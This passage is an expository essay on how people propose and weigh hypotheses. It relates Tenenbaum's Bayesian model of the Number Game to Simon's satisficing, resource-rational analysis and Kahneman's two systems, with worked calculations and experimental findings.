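# Bounded rationality and dual-process theory as models of proposing and re-weighing hypotheses

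## Why a learner cannot weigh every hypothesis

Bounded rationality and dual-process theory both describe how people think with limited time, memory and attention. Bounded rationality is the economist Herbert Simon's name for rational behaviour within the limits of an agent's information and computing power. Dual-process theory, best known from the work of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, separates fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Some cognitive scientists now use both ideas to describe inductive learning, the step from a few examples to a general rule. They propose that a learner thinks up a few candidate rules, or hypotheses, and then judges them against the evidence. They hold this view because there are far too many possible hypotheses for anyone to judge them all.

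### The Number Game

In what researchers now call the Number Game, a computer program accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 according to a hidden concept. The player learns that the program accepts 16 and has to judge which other numbers it would accept. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum opened his doctoral thesis, *A Bayesian framework for concept learning* (1999), with this task.

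Tenenbaum used the same task in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, showing eight people one or more examples of a concept and asking them to rate the probability that each of 30 test numbers belonged to it. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with slightly higher ones for numbers that resembled 16 in some way. They rated 8 above 9 or 6, and 17 above 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two near 1 and other numbers near 0, although the four examples also fit "even numbers" and "all numbers under 80". When the examples were 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, people accepted numbers close to the examples and became doubtful two or three steps below the smallest or above the largest.

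### Weighing hypotheses with Bayes' rule

Tenenbaum's explanation starts from a hypothesis space, the set of all the hypotheses a learner could in principle entertain. In the Number Game each hypothesis is a set of numbers, such as the even numbers. The learner's belief in a hypothesis before seeing any example is its prior. The likelihood is the probability of seeing these particular examples if the hypothesis is true, and the posterior is the learner's belief in the hypothesis after seeing them. Bayes' rule connects the three:

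P(h | X) = P(X | h) × P(h) ÷ Σ [P(X | h′) × P(h′)]

Here h is the hypothesis, X is the set of examples, P(h) is the prior, P(X | h) is the likelihood and P(h | X) is the posterior. The denominator sums over every hypothesis h′ in the space, which makes the posteriors add up to 1.

Suppose a learner has only three hypotheses: powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), even numbers, and all numbers from 1 to 100. Suppose too that the program is equally likely to pick any member of the concept as an example. Each member of a concept then has a likelihood of 1 divided by the concept's size, and any number outside the concept has a likelihood of 0.

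| Hypothesis | Members | Prior | Likelihood of 16 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior after 16 | Posterior after 16, 8, 2, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two | 6 | 0.1 | 1/6 | 0.0167 | 54% | 99.9% |
| Even numbers | 50 | 0.5 | 1/50 | 0.0100 | 33% | 0.1% |
| All numbers | 100 | 0.4 | 1/100 | 0.0040 | 13% | under 0.01% |

"Powers of two" starts with the lowest prior, but a single example makes it the most probable hypothesis. The likelihoods of separate examples multiply, so after four examples its likelihood is (1/6)⁴, about 0.0008, while that of "even numbers" is (1/50)⁴, about 0.00000016. The computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2006), in *Bayesian concept learning*, puts the ratio at almost 5,000 to 1, which outweighs the five-to-one advantage that "even numbers" had in the prior. If the concept were the even numbers, it would be a suspicious coincidence that all four examples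 were powers of two. Tenenbaum calls this preference for the smaller of two concepts that fit the examples the size principle.

The size principle alone would mislead a learner. "Powers of two except 32" has five members, so it fits the four examples about twice as well as the full set of six does. Only its low prior rules it out, because people find such a concept unnatural. The prior also carries background knowledge. In Murphy's example, someone who sees 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400 will expect 400 and doubt 1183 if they think an arithmetical rule produced the numbers, but will doubt 400 if they think the numbers are healthy cholesterol levels.

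To judge a new number, the learner adds up the posteriors of all the hypotheses that contain it, a step Tenenbaum calls hypothesis averaging. After 16 alone, the three-hypothesis learner gives 24 a probability of 46% (33% from the even numbers plus 13% from all numbers) and gives 23 only 13%. After four examples, both are close to zero. But after one example the learner is already certain that 64 belongs, since all three hypotheses contain it. Using the same data, the computer scientist Kevin Ellis reports in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) that Tenenbaum's players put 64 at only about 50%. The players evidently had other possibilities in mind, such as numbers near 16 or numbers ending in 6.

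Tenenbaum's full model has 5,083 hypotheses. Some are mathematical (odd numbers, squares, cubes, primes, multiples and powers of small numbers, numbers with the same last digit), and the rest are all the intervals of consecutive numbers between 1 and 100. Its predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in the players' ratings. A version that ignored the size of concepts accounted for 74%, and a version that picked the smallest fitting concept instead of averaging accounted for 47%.

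Those figures come from eight people and a handful of example sets, and the model has done less well in larger tests. Bigelow and Piantadosi (2016), in *A Large Dataset of Generalization Patterns in the Number Game*, collected 272,700 yes-or-no answers. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared versions of the model with these answers on a scale where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means none. After they tuned its balance between rules and intervals, the full model scored 0.30. Replacing its average over hypotheses with the single most probable hypothesis doubled the score to 0.60, which is good evidence that people keep several possibilities open. Dropping the size principle raised the score only slightly, to 0.33.

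Using the same answers, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, found a correlation of 0.66 between the Bayesian model and people. A neural network that they first trained to imitate the Bayesian model and then adjusted to human answers reached 0.81. After 66 and 78, for example, the Bayesian model gives "multiples of 6" a posterior of 0.53, but people largely overlook that rule and answer more as if the concept were the even numbers. Giving each hypothesis its own prior, fitted to the human answers, raised the Bayesian model's correlation only to 0.67, so a poor choice of priors is probably not the main reason for the mismatch.

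### Why the full calculation is out of reach

Tenenbaum chose the 5,083 hypotheses in advance, partly by extending an analysis of which digits people judge to be alike, and described them as only a fraction of the hypotheses people might bring to the task. Strictly, any set of numbers from 1 to 100 could be the concept, which gives 2 to the power 100 possible sets, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. About 8 × 10²⁸ of these contain 16, 8, 2 and 64. A machine that scored a billion sets a second would need about forty trillion years to score every possible set, yet people settle on an answer after four examples.

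A much smaller world has the same problem. The essay *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* describes days by four features, one with three possible values and three with two, which makes 24 kinds of day. There are 108 simple rules that fix each feature to one value or leave it open. But there are 2 to the power 24, or 16,777,216, possible sets of these kinds of day, and each additional kind doubles that total. A learner who considers only the 108 simple rules avoids this doubling but can never learn a concept outside them.

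Outside such closed worlds, the number of possible hypotheses has no limit, because people build new concepts by combining old ones. A child who knows the high-five can learn "high-five followed by a fist bump", one of Ellis's examples, and then extend that. Even in the Number Game, the possible descriptions are endless and include "odds but also 16" and "97 and 16". A learner who can think of more concepts has more of them to search, which the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has called the curse of a compositional mind.

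The denominator of Bayes' rule is the hard part to compute. It sums the prior times the likelihood over every hypothesis, and the learner needs that sum to know the posterior of even one. Comparing two hypotheses takes far less computation, since the sum is the same for both and cancels. In the table, "powers of two" leads after one example because its prior times likelihood is 0.0167, compared with 0.0100 for "even numbers". Once a learner has good candidates, little computation remains, so most of the work is in finding them.

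### Proposing a few hypotheses and re-weighing them

In the two-stage account, a generator proposes a few candidate hypotheses and an evaluator scores only those. Bonawitz and Griffiths (2010) expressed this as a two-step algorithm in *Deconfounding Hypothesis Generation and Evaluation in Bayesian Models*. The learner first draws a reduced set of hypotheses at random, with some more likely to be drawn than others. The learner then applies Bayes' rule to that set as if it were the whole space, so every hypothesis outside it gets a posterior of zero.

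The table illustrates this procedure with three candidates instead of thousands. If the generator includes "powers of two", the evaluator identifies it after four examples. If the generator proposes only "even numbers" and "all numbers", the evaluator gives "even numbers" about 95%, which is correct given those two candidates, and a fifth example of 32 would raise that figure further.

Ellis built a model of this kind in 2023, with a language model as the generator. In it, "a bottom-up generator proposes a bounded number of candidate concepts", and an evaluator then re-weighs them by checking them against each datum, with a prior also affecting the weights. Ellis wrote that this can be seen as a dual-process model, citing Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), and as a model of bounded rationality, citing Simon's 1955 article *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Quick, unreliable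 proposals resemble fast thinking, checking them one by one resembles slow thinking, and the limit on their number is a limit on computing power. Whether the resemblance is more than superficial depends on what Simon and Kahneman claimed and on how people come up with hypotheses.

### What is computed, and how

Bayes' rule and the two-stage account describe learning at different levels. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels: the problem a system solves and its ideal solution, the algorithm that carries out that solution, and the hardware that runs the algorithm. Tenenbaum offered the Bayesian model of the Number Game as a theory at the first level. It specifies which answers the examples justify and does not require anyone to hold 5,083 hypotheses in mind. The two-stage account is a theory at the second level, since it describes steps a learner might actually take.

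In *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015) recommend first defining the ideal solution without regard to any limits, then adding limits on time and memory and asking which procedure comes closest to that ideal. Psychologists call the result a rational process model when it is a specific algorithm that approximates the ideal with limited resources. Ellis claims that the 2023 model is a rational process model, but concedes that it does not explain how the generator works or how a person acquires one.

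A theory of how people reason has to account for their mistakes as well as their successes. In *Where do hypotheses come from?*, Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017) point out that errors can reveal which algorithm a person uses, but correct answers cannot, because every algorithm that computes the exact posterior gives the same answers. Many experiments have found that people are close to the Bayesian ideal when the experimenter lists the hypotheses, but systematically biased when they have to think of the hypotheses themselves. For example, their estimates lean towards whatever hypothesis the question mentions first. Dasgupta and colleagues also cite the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who began with circular planetary orbits and tried several other shapes before arriving at the ellipse. They attribute the delay to his failure for years to come up with the right hypothesis, not simply to a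 preference for circles.

Cases like Kepler's are hard to interpret from behaviour alone. When people overlook "multiples of 6" after 66 and 78, they may find the rule implausible, or it may never have come to mind. Bonawitz and Griffiths showed that a prior estimated from people's answers mixes the two, because a hypothesis that seldom comes to mind looks the same as one people consider unlikely. To separate the two, they gave people the missing hypothesis and asked them to rate it. In their experiment, people who had failed to discover a rule still rated it above its rivals once they saw it.

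## Simon's bounded rationality and the search for a good-enough hypothesis

Simon's 1955 article, which Ellis cites, is about choosing what to do, such as which chess move to play or what price to accept for a house. It does not discuss hypotheses. In the 1970s, Simon extended the same ideas to finding rules in data.

### The 1955 model of choice

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon criticised the "economic man" of traditional economics, an imaginary agent that knows the relevant facts about its surroundings, has stable preferences and can calculate which action leads to the result it likes best. Simon wanted a definition of rational behaviour that people and other organisms could meet. The article does not contain the phrase "bounded rationality", which he first used in 1957, as Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) note in *Simon's bounded rationality*.

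The model starts with the set of all alternatives open to the agent and a smaller set within it that the agent "considers". Each alternative has one or more possible outcomes, and a pay-off function gives each outcome a value. In one classical version of rational choice, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each alternative and picks the alternative with the highest total. To do this, the agent must foresee every outcome and be able to judge which of any two is better. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people make such calculations in situations of any complexity.

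Simon's main simplification was to give the pay-off only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. In his example, a man selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable, so any higher offer is satisfactory and any lower one is not. Psychologists call this boundary the aspiration level. The model treats offers of $16,000 and $25,000 alike, though a rational seller would prefer the larger one. Simon answered this objection by noting that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or reject each before seeing the next. He added that two values may be a good enough approximation if extra money matters much less above a certain price.

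When alternatives come up one by one, a satisficing agent takes the first satisfactory one. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, note that Simon later thought "best so far" summarized the idea better than "good enough". When offers on a house arrive, the environment fixes their order, so the model makes a definite prediction. A chess player who finds a forced mate also stops looking, but Simon admitted that he had no theory of the order in which players examine their moves. The two-stage account of learning has the same gap if it cannot explain which hypotheses come to mind first.

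Satisficing also does not require a single scale of value. Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige, but have no common unit for them. Simon's agent sets a separate aspiration level for each and accepts a job that meets them all.

Simon used chess to show how much computation an agent could save. Sixteen moves from a middle-game position, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, or about 32 choices per move. Simon's player examines only a few of these. The player picks a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, explores the opponent's replies and drops the move if one of them spoils the plan. In the two positions Simon tried, this left fewer than 100 lines of play to examine, though two positions analysed by Simon himself are thin evidence. He also noted that the saving depends on chess having enough winning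 positions that a player can recognise as won.

The procedure can fail when the chooser considers too narrow a set of options. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, an early draft of the article, Simon (1953) described an attacker who looks at only one part of the board. The opponent can then expose the mistake by attacking somewhere else.

Nothing guarantees that a satisfactory alternative exists. If the search keeps failing, Simon's agent can lower its aspiration level or widen the set of alternatives it considers. If satisfactory alternatives are easy to find, it can raise the level or narrow the set. Simon called an organism persistent if it mainly widens its search instead of lowering its aspiration level. He had some informal evidence that people widen their search. When he gave students and friends a problem in which one option would lead to either a very large profit or ruin,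 with no way to compute the odds, they were extremely reluctant to keep to the listed options and tried to invent safer ones.

### What the environment contributes

Simon dealt with the agent's surroundings in a sequel, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956). It describes an organism that looks for food in a kind of maze, with food at randomly scattered points. Four quantities decide whether it survives: the proportion of points with food (p), the number of paths leading on from each point (d), the number of moves ahead the organism can see (v) and the number of moves it can make between meals without starving (H). Each move brings about dᵛ new points into view, and the organism has to see food at least v moves before it would starve. This gives:

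risk of starving = (1 − p) to the power dᵛ × (H − v)

Suppose one point in a thousand has food, ten paths lead on from each point, and the organism can go twelve moves without eating. If it sees three moves ahead, each move reveals 1,000 new points, and its risk of starving before the next meal is about 1 in 8,000. If it sees only two moves ahead, the risk is more than 1 in 3. The organism explores at random until it sees food, then goes straight to it, without ever comparing the values of different paths. This strategy can be good enough in one environment but fail badly in a slightly poorer one.

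*Simon's Models of My Life* (2012) quotes a passage from his autobiography in which Simon compares satisficing to natural selection. Survivors need only be fitter than their competitors, so in his view selection "postulates satisficing, not optimizing". His best-known illustration is an ant crossing a beach, which he discusses in *The Psychology of Thinking*. The ant's path is irregular and hard to describe because the surface of the beach is complex, while the ant only deals with each obstacle as it meets it.

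The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski argues that Simon needed both the agent and the environment to explain behaviour. In *Models of Environment* (2016), he writes that the agent's inner structure stays the same across environments and limits how well it can adapt to any of them. So the first hypothesis a learner finds that fits the data can be a safe choice in one setting and a poor one in another, depending on how many wrong hypotheses also fit and whether the right one tends to come to mind early.

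### From choosing actions to finding rules

Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell described problem solving as a search. A problem has a starting state, a set of operations that change one state into another, and a test for whether a state is a solution. The simplest way to search is generate-and-test, in which one process produces candidates and another checks them. Simon thought of alternatives in general as the products of a generator. According to *Economic Rationality*, a set of course notes on his ideas, the alternatives are "given" only in the abstract sense that someone could define a generator that would eventually produce them all. In practice, an agent has only the ones its generator has produced so far.

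Karl Popper held that logic applies to how scientists test a theory but not to how they think of one. Simon disagreed in his 1973 paper *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* One of his examples is a sequence of letters that begins ABMCDMEFMGHM. A program could generate possible patterns blindly and test each one. It would find the pattern much sooner by looking in the sequence for letters that are the same, or next to each other in the alphabet, at regular distances. Every third letter is M, and the others run through the alphabet. Some ways of generating hypotheses are therefore better than others, and one can study them as methods.

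Simon also separated finding a pattern from predicting that it will continue. A learner can find the pattern in twelve letters without knowing what the next letters will be. In the Bayesian account of the Number Game, the evaluator uses the same posterior to measure how well a hypothesis explains the examples and how far to trust it on new ones.

In 1974, Simon and Glenn Lea argued that rule-finding and problem solving, which psychologists had treated as separate topics, are both searches, but that finding a rule involves two spaces, one of possible rules and one of instances. The learner proposes a rule from the first space and tests it on instances from the second. In the Number Game, the rules are the candidate concepts and the instances are numbers.

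Unlike players of the Number Game, who do not choose their examples, scientists choose their experiments. David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar studied this in *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (1988). They taught 20 adults to program an electronic toy vehicle and asked them to find out what an unfamiliar key did. The key repeated the last few instructions in the program, and a number set how many, but participants often first supposed that it repeated the whole program. They thought of new hypotheses mainly by searching their memory or by generalising from the results of their experiments.

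In a second study, Klahr and Dunbar asked people to think of hypotheses before running any experiments. They report that those who failed to think of the correct rule at this stage later found it only by generalising from experimental results. This is evidence against a model in which people simply draw hypotheses from a fixed mental list, since for these people the data helped to produce the hypothesis as well as to test it.

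Klahr and Dunbar also tested children. About 10% of them discovered the rule, compared with 95% of the adults. The children had trouble both generating and evaluating hypotheses. They proposed different hypotheses from the adults, did not move on to a new kind of hypothesis and did not check whether their ideas agreed with earlier results. *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 1995) later added searches for ways of representing the data and for kinds of experiment to run.

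Simon, in *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, concluded that science needs no special theory of discovery, because discovery uses the same processes as other problem solving. A critique, *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*, objects that his claims about discovery lack evidence and ignore the social side of science. The toy-vehicle studies partly answer this objection with evidence that individual adults combine the search for rules with the search for experiments when there is one hidden rule to find, but they do not test how a scientific community comes to a new theory.

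### Stopping at the first fit or comparing rivals

Satisficing and re-weighing can lead to different answers from the same data. Suppose a player of the Number Game sees 16, 8, 2 and 64 and first thinks of "even numbers". A satisficer who checks only whether a hypothesis fits every example accepts this one, stops searching, and expects 10 and 38 to belong as well.

A player who re-weighs considers both "even numbers" and "powers of two". Both fit all four examples, but the size principle favours "powers of two" by about 4,800 to 1, which easily outweighs its lower prior. This player gives 10 and 38 almost no chance of belonging. The satisficer checked one hypothesis against the four numbers and the re-weigher checked two, so the better answer took four extra checks, plus the work of thinking of a second hypothesis.

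Making the satisficer more demanding solves only part of the problem. Suppose it accepts a hypothesis only if the likelihood of the examples is above one in a million. After four examples, "even numbers" fails this test and "powers of two" passes. But the likelihood shrinks with every example, and after eight examples, some of them repeated, "powers of two" would fail too. The satisficer could instead accept only small concepts, such as those with no more than ten members. It would then reject "even numbers" when that is the right answer, until enough failed searches made it lower its standard. Simon's aspiration level can be lowered in this way, and a satisficer that starts with a high standard and relaxes it slowly will often choose the same hypothesis as a re-weigher.

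A satisficer can stop searching before a better hypothesis comes to mind. If an agent instead only re-weighs a fixed set of candidates, the best of a poor set can end up close to certain. Simon's agent judges each candidate by a standard that doesn't depend on the others in the set, so it can find them all unsatisfactory and keep searching.

Tenenbaum's players rated the other even numbers near 0 after these four examples, so they did not stop at "even numbers". That does not show that they compared hypotheses, because "powers of two" may have come to mind first. Graded answers after a single example do not show it either, because the published ratings are averages. If eight people each stop at a different hypothesis, their average will look like the judgement of one person weighing several.

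Other theorists have used satisficing in accounts of reasoning. The psychologist Jonathan Evans, for example, included it in a dual-process theory of how people think about hypotheses. Some recent work brings it closer to re-weighing. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) models the choices of an agent that has not yet reached its target, and treats satisficing as a form of Bayesian weighting.

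Ellis's model uses Simon's considered set but not his stopping rule, since it weighs every proposed concept, however well the first one fits. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described two ways to satisfice. One can find the best solution for a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. He thought neither was better in general. Re-weighing a few hypotheses as if they were the only ones is satisficing of the first kind, so Ellis's reference to Simon is fair, although the model does not satisfice in the narrower sense of Simon (1955).

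### The dispute over resource rationality

Another possible rule is to stop thinking when further thought would cost more than it is worth. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, built a method for modelling the mind on this idea. Out of all the procedures that a particular brain can run, a resource-rational mind uses the one that does best after allowing for the cost of computation:

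best procedure = the procedure with the highest value of (expected benefit of its result − expected cost of running it)

Suppose a right answer earns 10 points, and thinking of a hypothesis and checking it takes effort equal to 1 point. If a second hypothesis would raise the learner's chance of being right from 60% to 90%, it would add 3 points on average, so the learner should look for it. If a third would raise the chance only to 95%, it would add half a point, so the learner should stop at two. The same comparison determines how many samples to draw in a model that proposes hypotheses at random. Unlike a satisficer, this learner does not need an aspiration level, because it stops when the expected gain from another hypothesis is less than the effort.

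Economists have long treated bounded rationality as optimisation under constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces the approach to George Stigler's 1961 work on the cost of information, and describes its agents as maximisers once the theorist has listed their constraints. On this view, people behave as if they were solving the optimisation problem, whatever their actual thought process.

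Simon wrote in 1955 that if an agent could measure both its pay-offs and the cost of finding new alternatives, one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence in searching. But his central argument was that an organism "does not in general know these costs". His appendix gives the case of a seller who can calculate the best price to accept each day by working backwards from the last day on which the house must sell. Suppose one offer arrives each day for three days, and each is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On the last day the seller takes whatever comes, which is worth $15,000 on average. On the second day the seller should therefore refuse anything below $15,000. Waiting until the second day is then worth $16,000 on average, so on the first day the seller should accept only $18,000.

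This calculation uses the probability of every possible offer on every future day. Simon thought a real seller would start with a high price and adjust it up or down in response to offers, without calculating any probabilities.

In the 1960s, the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that, under the ordinary theory of rational choice, a person betting on a distant digit of π ought to calculate it, even if the work costs more than the prize. He wanted the theory to account for the effort of thinking but suspected that this would lead to a paradox, because deciding how long to think also takes effort, which would have to be accounted for in turn, and so on without end.

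The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer takes Simon's side. In *Towards a Rational Theory of Heuristics* (2016), he says that a theory of bounded rationality should describe how people actually decide and should cover situations where nobody can calculate the best action. Artinger and colleagues, who include Gigerenzer, accept that optimising sets the standard when the alternatives, outcomes and probabilities are all known, and that satisficing usually does worse in those cases. But they argue that satisficing can do better than more complex methods when people cannot foresee all the possible outcomes, or when a problem is too large for any computer to solve exactly.

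Gigerenzer's group also disputes that a simple method must give up accuracy to save effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes tests in which counting the cues for and against a prediction beat linear regression, a standard statistical method, on new cases when there were few data to learn from. The regression had fitted chance patterns in the small sample. In such a case, a person who ignores information may be right more often as well as quicker, and a model that only sets accuracy against effort would not explain why.

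The main reply in defence of resource rationality is that the theorist, not the agent, does the optimising. Lieder and Griffiths offer their account as a way to work out which procedures the mind is likely to use. Evolution or learning could have supplied a good procedure without anyone calculating it. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) had earlier suggested a similar solution to the paradox.

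In the 2012 paper, the agent cannot reason about its own limits. It draws a number of options, keeps the best and stops when it feels that more searching is not worth the effort. The agent does no calculation, so there is no endless regress of reasoning about how much to reason. An observer works out how the agent's choices change with the number of draws. If there are 100 equally likely options, an agent that makes 10 random draws with replacement will find the best one about 10% of the time, and with 100 draws it will find it about 63% of the time.

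Simon's article is compatible with this. He wrote that the two viewpoints were not "antithetical", and that we usually need a broader standard that covers both ways of deciding to ask whether one is more rational than the other. Resource rationality can provide such a standard. It is bounded rationality in the wide sense that most researchers now use, since it takes the agent's limits into account. But it differs from Simon's description of how people choose, and it does not answer his point that people often do not know the costs.

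The reply also works better for problems like the Number Game, where a theorist can list the hypotheses, set the priors and compare search procedures. When people build new concepts out of old ones, neither they nor the theorist can list the possibilities. A resource-rational model of that kind of learning has to assume a smaller space of hypotheses or a short list of procedures, and the procedure it identifies is best only under those assumptions.

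## Kahneman's two systems and what they say about where hypotheses come from

Simon left open why people think of some options before others. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career on that question, and on how often people check the first thing that comes to mind. Like Simon's 1955 article, his work is about judgement and choice. He did not offer it as a theory of how people learn rules from examples.

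### System 1 and System 2

In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) divided thinking into two kinds, using labels from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. System 1 operations are fast, automatic, effortless and associative, and hard to control or change. System 2 operations are slower, deliberate and effortful, run one after another and can follow rules. Scientific American's *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from Kahneman's 2011 book, illustrates System 1 with a photograph of a woman's face. Readers see that she is angry as quickly as they see that her hair is dark. Most people need System 2 to multiply 17 by 24.

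System 1 produces impressions, which are involuntary and need not be in words. Kahneman uses "judgement" to mean something explicit and intentional, even if the person keeps it private. System 2 is therefore involved in every judgement, even if it only accepts an impression from System 1. Kahneman acknowledged that describing a system as endorsing an answer is anthropomorphic.

In a version of the lecture for economists, Kahneman credited Simon with the idea of bounded rationality and described his own research with the psychologist Amos Tversky as an attempt to map it. They looked for systematic differences between people's actual beliefs and choices and the best ones according to theories of rational choice. Simon had proposed a procedure, whereas Kahneman and Tversky mostly collected errors and inferred the thinking behind them.

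### Why some thoughts come first

Kahneman called the ease with which a thought comes to mind its accessibility. Someone looking at a tower of blocks has an immediate impression of its height, but has to work out how much ground the blocks would cover if laid flat. When the same blocks lie flat, the area is obvious and the height of the tower they could form takes effort to work out, even though both arrangements contain the same information.

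What people notice first depends on the object, how much a feature stands out, where they direct their attention, what they have just heard, and their mood. Practice matters too. Years of play make good moves and useful patterns more accessible to a chess master than to a novice.

Accessibility plays roughly the same role in Kahneman's account as the proposal distribution in a two-stage model of learning, which is the probability with which the generator puts forward each hypothesis. A model-builder has to specify this distribution or get it from something like a language model. Kahneman had only a list of things that raise or lower accessibility, and did not expect a general theory soon. He argued that accessibility was still testable, since judgements about less accessible properties should take longer and suffer more when people are doing a second task. But his list does not predict which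 rule a person will think of first after seeing 66 and 78 in the Number Game.

### Answering an easier question

Kahneman and the psychologist Shane Frederick explained many errors of judgement by attribute substitution. A person who has to judge one attribute, such as probability, instead judges a related one that comes more readily to mind, usually without noticing. For example, someone asked what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year may answer according to how easily they can recall such break-ups.

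The best evidence in Kahneman's lecture comes from a study of an imaginary graduate student, Tom W., described as intelligent, orderly, rather uncreative and not very interested in other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group estimated how many students each field had. A third group, of psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The researchers told this group that the description came from old personality tests of doubtful value, so they should have relied mainly on the sizes of the fields. Instead, their ranking correlated 0.97 with the ranking by resemblance, even though the fields Tom resembled most tended to be small.

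In Bayes' rule, the size of a field gives the prior, and Tom's resemblance to its students is a rough guide to the likelihood. Suppose the description fits library science students ten times as well as humanities students, but there are thirty times as many humanities students. Tom is then three times as likely to be studying the humanities. The psychology students ranked the fields almost as if field size did not matter. Dasgupta and colleagues described people as coming close to the Bayesian ideal when the experimenter lists the hypotheses, but these students were an exception, even though they had a complete list of nine fields and knew some statistics.

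In a similar study, Kahneman and Tversky described a woman called Linda who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. When people ranked statements about her by probability, 89% put "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". The first cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When people ranked the statements by resemblance, 85% put the two in the same order, which is reasonable for that question.

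Substitution also affects how people combine evidence. In one kind of problem, one urn contains 70% red balls and 30% white, another has the opposite mix, and a sample comes from one of them. If the two urns start out equally likely, each red ball multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly red urn by 7/3 and each white ball multiplies them by 3/7. Three red balls and no white ones give odds of about 13 to 1. Seven red and three white give about 30 to 1, because there are four more red balls than white. Kahneman wrote that people would be much more confident after the three red balls than after the larger sample, since they judge by the proportion of red. He made up these samples to illustrate a pattern in earlier experiments.

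The evaluator in a two-stage model goes through the data one by one and multiplies. People who judge the urns by proportion also use the evidence, but they take an average where Bayes' rule needs a product. Kahneman thought this kind of substitution was a general characteristic of System 1 and incompatible with Bayesian belief. On his account, then, fast thinking both proposes answers and evaluates them by a non-Bayesian standard.

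### How carefully people check

In Kahneman and Frederick's chapter *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), System 1 "quickly proposes" intuitive answers and System 2 monitors their quality. This wording is close to that of the two-stage account, but they thought the monitoring was normally lax. Their best-known example is a puzzle that Frederick gave to students: A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

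When told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, almost everyone first thinks the ball costs 10 cents. The bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. Kahneman reported that 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan got it wrong, and he concluded that these students had answered without checking.

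In the two-stage account, learners go wrong mainly because they never think of the right hypothesis. The evaluator scores every candidate, so it would reject 10 cents at once. In Kahneman's account, people go wrong because they skip an easy check. Both failures can occur together, because someone satisfied with 10 cents has no reason to think of 5. Error rates alone do not show which failure came first. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* (2023) reviews later evidence that people who get such problems right often had the right answer from the start.

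Checking fails more often when people are short of time, have a second task to do or are in a good mood. People who score higher on intelligence tests, enjoy thinking or have studied statistics do better, but knowing a rule helps only if they think of it at the right moment. The psychologist Richard Nisbett and colleagues gave people problems with the same logical structure on different subjects. People were most likely to reason statistically about games of chance, and did so occasionally about sport and rarely about an individual's personality.

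Kahneman listed four ways in which someone can arrive at a judgement:

- An intuitive answer comes to mind and System 2 endorses it.
- An intuitive answer comes to mind, and the person adjusts it to take account of something else. The adjustment is usually too small.
- No intuitive answer comes to mind, and System 2 produces one.
- An intuitive answer comes to mind, but the person sees that it breaks a rule they accept and holds it back.

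He ordered the list from what he thought most common to least common, but he based that order on casual observation and said that nobody could measure the frequencies precisely. None of the four consists of drawing up several answers and giving each a weight.

### One interpretation at a time

Kahneman explained why people rarely have several intuitive answers in mind at once. One of his examples is a shape that people read as a letter when it appears among letters and as a number when it appears among numbers. Someone who sees it in only one of these contexts does not notice that it is ambiguous. As Kahneman put it, competing interpretations of reality "appear to suppress each other". He contrasted this with uncertainty about events in the world, which people easily recognize, as when either horse might win a close race. In intuition, they do not feel uncertain about how to interpret what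 they see.

The psychologist Gary Klein found something similar in his studies of experienced decision makers under pressure, such as fire captains. They rarely had to choose between options, because usually only one came to mind. Kahneman treated this as the central finding about intuitive decisions. But Klein studied experts, whose first idea is often a good one, so the finding may not hold for a person facing an unfamiliar sequence of numbers.

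Kahneman assigns doubt to System 2 and says it requires a person to realise that they could hold incompatible thoughts about the same thing. In his 2011 book, which Ellis cites, he makes the point more strongly, writing that System 1 keeps no record of the alternatives it has rejected, or even that there were any.

In a Bayesian model of the Number Game, a learner who has seen only the number 16 spreads belief over many concepts. On Kahneman's account, doing so would take deliberate effort. A learner relying on System 1 would think of one concept, perhaps "even numbers", and feel fairly sure of it.

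### Evans's heuristic-analytic theory

Jonathan Evans's 2006 paper *The heuristic-analytic theory of reasoning* presents the dual-process theory that most closely matches proposing and checking hypotheses. It covers how people think through possibilities of any kind, including hypotheses, the premises of an argument and the results of an action. In this theory, fast heuristic processes, which work before a person is aware of them, build a mental model of one possibility. Slower analytic processes then work with that model and may evaluate it.

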